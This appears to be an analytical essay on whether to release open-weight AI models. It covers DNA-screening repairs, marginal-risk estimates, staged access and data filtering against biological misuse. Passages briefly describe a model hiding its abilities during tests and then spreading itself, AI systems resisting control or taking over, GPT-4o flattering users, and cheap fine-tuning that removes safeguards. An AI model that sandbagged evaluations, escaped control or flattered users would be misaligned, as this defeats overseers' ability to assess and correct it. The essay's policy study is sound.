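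The researchers kept the weakness secret while they repaired it. They began in late 2023 and spent ten months working with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They published in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the most sensitive data and code are available only through a non-profit, where a committee of experts checks who is asking and why. Approved researchers then sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

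Weaker tools therefore gave a useful warning. Researchers could test them without a developer's permission, which counts somewhat in favour of open release, but anyone hostile could have run the same test. The warning also came from a few specialists who went looking for a weakness, and public familiarity with the programs played no obvious part. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) concludes that defenders can strengthen screening if evaluators get an early signal and something to test against. It cautions that assessing a biological risk may take weeks or months, while programmers can often fix software faster.

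The repair probably won't work indefinitely. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for perhaps many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that checking orders against lists will likely fail to catch AI-generated agents over time. The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic. In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025), he expects AI to improve faster at creating something deadly than at detecting the components.

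Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, imagined screening software that updates continually, as Windows does, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes a deeper change, judging an order by what the resulting protein would do, regardless of what it looks like. That should stay effective longer, because a protein has to function to cause harm. It is still mostly a research plan, and it starts with toxins because they are the easiest case.

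Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check the customer. Better design tools don't weaken this defence, because it doesn't depend on the DNA sequence. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), the best AI model cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's review. The study recommends that people keep making the final decision, because the models still make too many errors for security work. However, a malicious person with a genuine laboratory job might pass. CSIS also describes screening as uneven across the industry, and one company's checks do little if a buyer can order from another that is less careful.

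### Were earlier institutions useful later?

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in the year after ChatGPT's launch, and by 2026 the institute was measuring the hacking ability of open models. These measurements gave defenders an estimate of how much time they had, although it is harder to show that anyone used the time better as a result. An institute also needs access to the models it is supposed to test. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had not given the British institute their frontier models before release, reportedly in part because it was difficult to deal with institutes in several countries.

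CSIS has proposed that CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, test biological design tools as well. The proposal suggests one advantage of already having such a body, since giving existing evaluators a new subject is probably quicker than asking a legislature to create a new agency.

The DNA study is the clearest case of a procedure carrying over to a different kind of threat, here from software to biology. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team adopted the methods of a computer emergency response team, a group that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The first such team was formed in 1988, after a worm disrupted much of the early internet. The procedure came from decades of software failures, not from the gradual release of AI.

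Legal powers have a mixed record. The American telecoms regulator could apply an old law on automated calls to cloned voices, but Ofcom found that Britain's Online Safety Act didn't reach the images people made privately with Grok. Biosecurity also has rules that are too specific. A rule based on a list doesn't cover a new threat until somebody updates the list, and the editorial *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* (2026) observes that most rules in force still apply to named pathogens and listed sequences, even though researchers have begun to think in terms of capabilities.

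### False confidence

Practice with mild threats can also leave people worse prepared, which is the most serious objection to relying on it. At both Fideuram and the engineering firm Arup, a call seemed to confirm a forged message. Hearing or seeing a colleague used to be a sensible check against such messages, but it helped the criminals once AI could imitate voices and faces.

Experience with old fakes can also mislead people about new ones. Suppose half the clips someone watches are fake, and they judge them as well as the volunteers in the DF26 test did. Of the clips they accepted as genuine, a little over a quarter would be fake if the fakes were of the older kinds, and nearly two in five if they were of the newest. A viewer who had learned from the older clips how far to trust their own judgement would be much too confident about the newest ones.

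Institutions can also put their money and attention into the previous problem. After Stable Diffusion, lawmakers spent years on labelling and removal rules, which did nothing for a hospital that faced AI-built exploits in 2026. The rules were not meant to help with that, but they took up some of the limited time that legislators and regulators have. In biology, institutions could treat a 97% detection rate as a reason to stop looking for gaps, although it covers only the designs that one team tested.

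Safety nets don't always make people careless, however. The regulator found no evidence that expecting a refund under the British rule made customers significantly less careful with their money, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The finding covers only the rule's early period.

The best reply to the objection is that the general capacity to respond carries over, even though people shouldn't expect a particular defence to. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity resilience. Measuring whether a response works is the part of resilience that matters most for preventing false confidence. If better design tools arrived, a company that kept testing its DNA-screening update would see the detection rate fall, but one that installed the update and forgot about it would not.

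Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, suggests building some of this capacity into software. Banks already use models that learn what normal transactions look like and flag unusual ones within milliseconds, and Nouri wants similar systems for power grids and DNA orders. They could catch an attack that nobody had seen before, as long as it looked abnormal. That is a reasonable hope for power grids, which behave fairly regularly, but abnormal DNA orders will be harder to spot because scientists order new sequences all the time for good reasons.

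General capacity also runs out. When AI began to find large numbers of software flaws in 2026, maintainers had an established procedure for handling reports but too few people to keep up with the repairs.

Much of this capacity can come from drills. A bank can call its own staff with a cloned voice, and a hospital can practise restoring its backups. The American research agency DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and Nouri credits it with showing that such systems could do this work automatically. A hosted model is enough for many such exercises. The DNA study used programs that anyone could download, but only a small team of specialists needed them, and that team could have done the same work with restricted access.

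## When does the argument turn against open release?

People can learn from a harmful technology if they notice the harm, survive it and have time to respond before something worse arrives. The crude image generators of 2022 met those conditions for society as a whole, though not for every victim. A pandemic might not meet them, and an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist control would not. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and this matters more as the worst plausible outcome becomes more severe.

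### What irreversibility costs

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

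Suppose a model does h dollars of harm a month. A careful host notices after n months and withdraws it. An open model goes on doing harm until society has a working defence, after d months. The extra cost of having published the weights is then

extra harm = h × (d − n)

If n is 1 and d is 30, a model that does $1 million of harm a month costs an extra $29 million, and one that does $1 billion a month costs an extra $29 billion. Society learns most of what it can in the first month either way, so the benefit of exposure doesn't grow with the cost. The formula also assumes steady harm. If the harm comes as a single catastrophe, society has no first month in which to learn.

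### Which risks give a warning?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says he thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. He therefore proposes that campaigners use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

AI takeover passes this test. A very capable system seeking power would try not to alarm anyone until it was sure of winning, and the research needed to prevent this could take years. Still, Alexander doesn't conclude that governments should ban open weights now. He puts the best open models about six months behind the best hosted ones, so if the hosted models were safe, they could warn people about a dangerous open model that came later and help them prepare. But he also says nobody yet knows how to make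 such systems safe.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, disputes a stronger version of this reassurance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had told the post's author that by 2028 far more powerful closed systems would probably detect any terrorist group using an open model. The author replies that this would require monitoring users of open models worldwide, which few AI leaders will publicly support and no country could arrange alone. The author still calls open models a public good and does not want to regulate them yet.

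Hacking doesn't meet Alexander's test for when the argument turns against open release. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and then either defenders will cope or governments will ban open weights. He doesn't think governments would let the internet collapse without acting.

Bioterrorism is in between. Attackers outside governments have mostly been incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of their attacks is zero. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would then frighten governments into acting.

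Alexander also gives the strongest objection to his own argument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval. With invented figures, if attempts happen at random once every two years on average and the interval lasts a year, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. He thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent. If it doubles their number, the chance of no warning is still about 37%. He adds that hacking alone would probably get the public's attention, but people frightened by hacking might fix software without guarding against biological attacks.

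Waiting for a first, smaller disaster before banning open release has another drawback. The ban stops the next model, but every downloaded copy of the last one stays in use. That may be tolerable if the last model only doubled the danger and every country with a leading open developer joins the ban.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to quantify the biological case. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, a hosted model, would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons.

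Greenblatt guesses that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected hosted ones existed. This is an average over possible outcomes, and in most years the toll would be far lower. Most of the expected deaths come from the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise that chance by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.

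These two figures don't quite produce the headline number:

| Added chance per year | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |

To reach 100,000 expected deaths with a COVID-sized toll, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, more than three times the 0.1% Greenblatt starts from. Worse pandemics could make up the difference, since an extra 0.01% chance of one that killed 700 million people would add 70,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt says rare, extreme events account for much of the risk, so he may have had something like this in mind, but he doesn't show the calculation and calls the estimate quite uncertain.

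He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for a pandemic's wider economic damage. At that value, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To break even, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to the world's output than the same models would add as hosted products. He doubts that they would. With 30,000 deaths, the required gain falls to between 0.03% and 0.3%, which is easier to imagine.

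### Why he might accept the cost

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, because he worries much more about later systems. He estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, and puts expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce that number by making the public more aware of what AI can do and by helping safety researchers outside AI companies.

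Twenty percent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. A release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. This explains how Greenblatt can accept so many deaths, but it makes his conclusion fragile. If the release raised the risk of takeover by the same fraction, for instance by helping more groups build powerful AI, it would double the loss. Nobody can measure effects that small, and Greenblatt says he hasn't fully justified his view of whether release raises or lowers the risk. Someone who expects a later toll a thousand times smaller would need the release to cut it by about 6% to make up for each year of deaths.

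He therefore doesn't campaign for release. Release would impose what he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he thinks other causes are a better use of effort. He also thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

He also doesn't want people who worry mainly about takeover to campaign against release at this level, because open models are popular and a fight with their supporters would hurt the campaigners' cause. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises and tell the truth about their tests.

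His view reverses for more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thinks the same is probably true of models that greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons, though he is less sure. He also opposes releases that would reveal important new training methods to rivals. But if researchers had basically solved the problem of AI systems pursuing their own goals, he might come to favour very capable open models, depending on the biological risk.

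Greenblatt's reversal is awkward for the adaptation argument. He tolerates open release mainly because it helps people prepare for much stronger systems, but he would stop tolerating it around when those systems begin to arrive.

### Objections from readers

Some readers thought the estimate was too high. One pointed to a contest in which Bruce Schneier invited ideas for cheap, devastating terrorist attacks. Entrants supplied plenty, yet real terrorists don't seem to use them, which suggests that few terrorists are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but said a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

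In a comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year with past deaths from epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year, which would be about 2.36 million people in 2025. Greenblatt's figure would raise that by about 4%. Grilo didn't know whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but didn't think they were public yet.

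Other readers thought he had left out some harms. Pandemics may make societies worse at thinking clearly, just when they have to make decisions about AI. A state such as North Korea, which probably couldn't train a leading model, could adapt somebody else's. A model might also hide its abilities during the developer's tests, and then spread by itself once the weights were public. This last worry especially undermines staged release, because assessments between steps are useless if the model can hide its abilities during them.

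One commenter found it suspicious that companies with a financial interest in closed AI kept warning that open AI was deadly, and compared their warnings to the government's old campaign against encryption. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Another commenter replied that people had found Grok 3 would give out recipes for chemical weapons. xAI could hurry to change the model's behaviour because xAI hosted it.

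### The case for lasting restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that whether a technology should spread depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. If it favours defenders, it should spread widely. If it favours attackers, the paper treats its spread as debatable when the harm stays local, but says governments should limit it when the harm can grow to a catastrophe.

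They put AI that can design pathogens in the last group because viruses copy themselves, vaccines take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. They also put attacks on power and water systems there, because operators often can't stop the machinery to install a fix, or depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome are in a better position. "Hacking" is therefore too broad a category for a release decision, because the same model may be tolerable for browsers but disastrous for a waterworks.

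Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be much worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are more likely to use them that way. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and think rivals would cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did over loose nuclear material.

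They dismiss a treaty to pause AI development because nobody could verify it. A ban on publishing weights is easier to check, since anyone can download a published model and test it, but by then the release can't be undone. It is also hard to decide when a model counts as "expert". Greenblatt noted that three hosted models of early 2025 already beat expert virologists on the best public test of practical virology, yet he gave only about a 35% chance that one of them, OpenAI's o3, could substantially help an amateur. Toner's objection that restriction only delays the spread of a capability applies here too, but for a pathogen with no vaccine, a delay of even a few years might be very valuable.

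### Compared with what?

Defenders of open release usually reply that critics exaggerate how much risk open models add. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for measuring this marginal risk, which they summarised in Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first identifies who might cause what harm, then asks how serious the threat is without open models and what defences already exist. Next, the analyst estimates how much risk open weights add and how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

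A 2023 MIT study, cited as a cautionary example, found that open models could help people look for information on making pandemic pathogens, and recommended keeping model weights from spreading. It did not compare the models with an ordinary web search. When RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in sexual deepfakes. They warned that a low marginal risk today doesn't rule out a high one later. Two and a half years later, the finding about software flaws was out of date, because an open model could build attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

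OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, August 2025). The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in biology. This test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Yet as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

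Developers who judge each release only by its marginal risk can miss how much the total risk has grown, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in a row each raise the danger by 10% and consider that immaterial, the danger ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), though no single release appears to have caused the increase. A regulator would need to compare each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with last month's releases.

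### Stages and tiers

Several groups want access to depend on evidence, a position between free release and a ban. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that whether a release is safe depends on both the model and the defences around it. Selected defenders would use the model first. Approved groups could then adapt it on the company's servers or study its internals, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company would stop at any stage if the evidence didn't support going further, but a model it held back could become safe to release later as defences improved.

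People who can adapt a model on the company's servers get much of what they want from open weights, and the company keeps control of the model. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. It also admits that the stages conflict to some extent. Defenders learn by using capable models, but each time access widens, more attackers get in, and if the stages take too long, what the defenders learned goes out of date.

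Thinking Machines' own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, didn't really test the idea. The company examined them in-house, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests. It published the weights because they added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Under this marginal-risk standard, the company didn't need to show that defenders were ready, because they already faced models at least as dangerous.

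*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes different tiers of access for different models. Most models would stay open. For a powerful model with clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without downloading the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

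A sandbox is much safer than an approved download, because one leaked copy of the model ends the restriction, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. *Beyond the Binary* also rejects waiting for clear evidence of harm, on the grounds that society may discover it has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused a published model. Alexander advises nearly the opposite. Part of the disagreement is about politics, since Alexander is asking which early fights campaigners could win.

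### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched the training documents for specific terms related to biological threats. In the two-step version, a small AI classifier then selected which documents to remove from those with at least two matches. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

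The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions on harmless topics that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

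The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject to see how quickly they would learn it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An extra safeguard prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both trained the models on the subject and supplied the information.

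Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later improved the filtering by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, understood medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

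But 10,000 steps of training is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost around $50. They also trained protein models without any examples from viruses, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but left them about as good with other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, for at most about $80 for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that people might recover harmful abilities from filtered biological models. These findings matter for release decisions because, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*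 (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish weights.

The best recent result is encouraging but small. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with making a model unlearn medical text during its original training. An attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. If the cost of the $50 attack rose by the same factor, it would still be only about $1,000.

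Besides money for computing, an attacker needs the right data and some skill in training models. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology data might cut the risk to a half or a third. That seems reasonable for amateurs working alone, but one skilled person could restore the knowledge and post the resulting model for everyone. People have already shared thousands of open models with their safeguards removed.

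Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Much of biology consists of specific experimental findings that a developer can leave out of the training data. In hacking, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about software flaws couldn't help repair them. Filtering can fail even in biology, and Casper and colleagues mention that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It makes sense as an extra precaution for a model that a developer has other good reasons to publish.

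### Who would decide that society is ready?

Thinking Machines hasn't yet said how it would handle the hardest parts of its plan: what evidence would justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process and how to measure readiness. It promises a more detailed framework, but until then it will decide whether the world can cope with a model that it wants to publish.

Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. This would be more independent, but the institutes have different priorities, and some may lack the authority to see a model before release. Without shared rules, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes one with similar abilities.

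The tests also need work. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for measuring how dangerous an open model becomes after someone alters it. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in training steps, tokens, computing power or labour, so a safeguard can look strong by one measure and weak by another. For example, the 10,000 training steps in *Deep Ignorance* sound like a lot of work for an attacker, but they cost only $50.

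Readiness would need a different measure for each danger. For hacking, an institute could track how long hospitals and utilities take to install urgent fixes, and compare that with how fast the new model turns a fix into an attack. For biology, it could send test orders to DNA suppliers, including orders for redesigned proteins, and count how many they stop. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of orders and customers could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help with advanced weapons research. If he is right, suppliers' failure rates are a better guide to whether a model that helps amateurs is safe to publish than another test of the model would be.

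Somebody would also have to decide what to do when the test results are unclear, as they often will be. With open weights, the sensible default is to delay release, at least where the worst case is a pandemic. But delay does little if another developer publishes an equally capable model the next month, so the countries with leading open developers would have to agree on the test and on who applies it.
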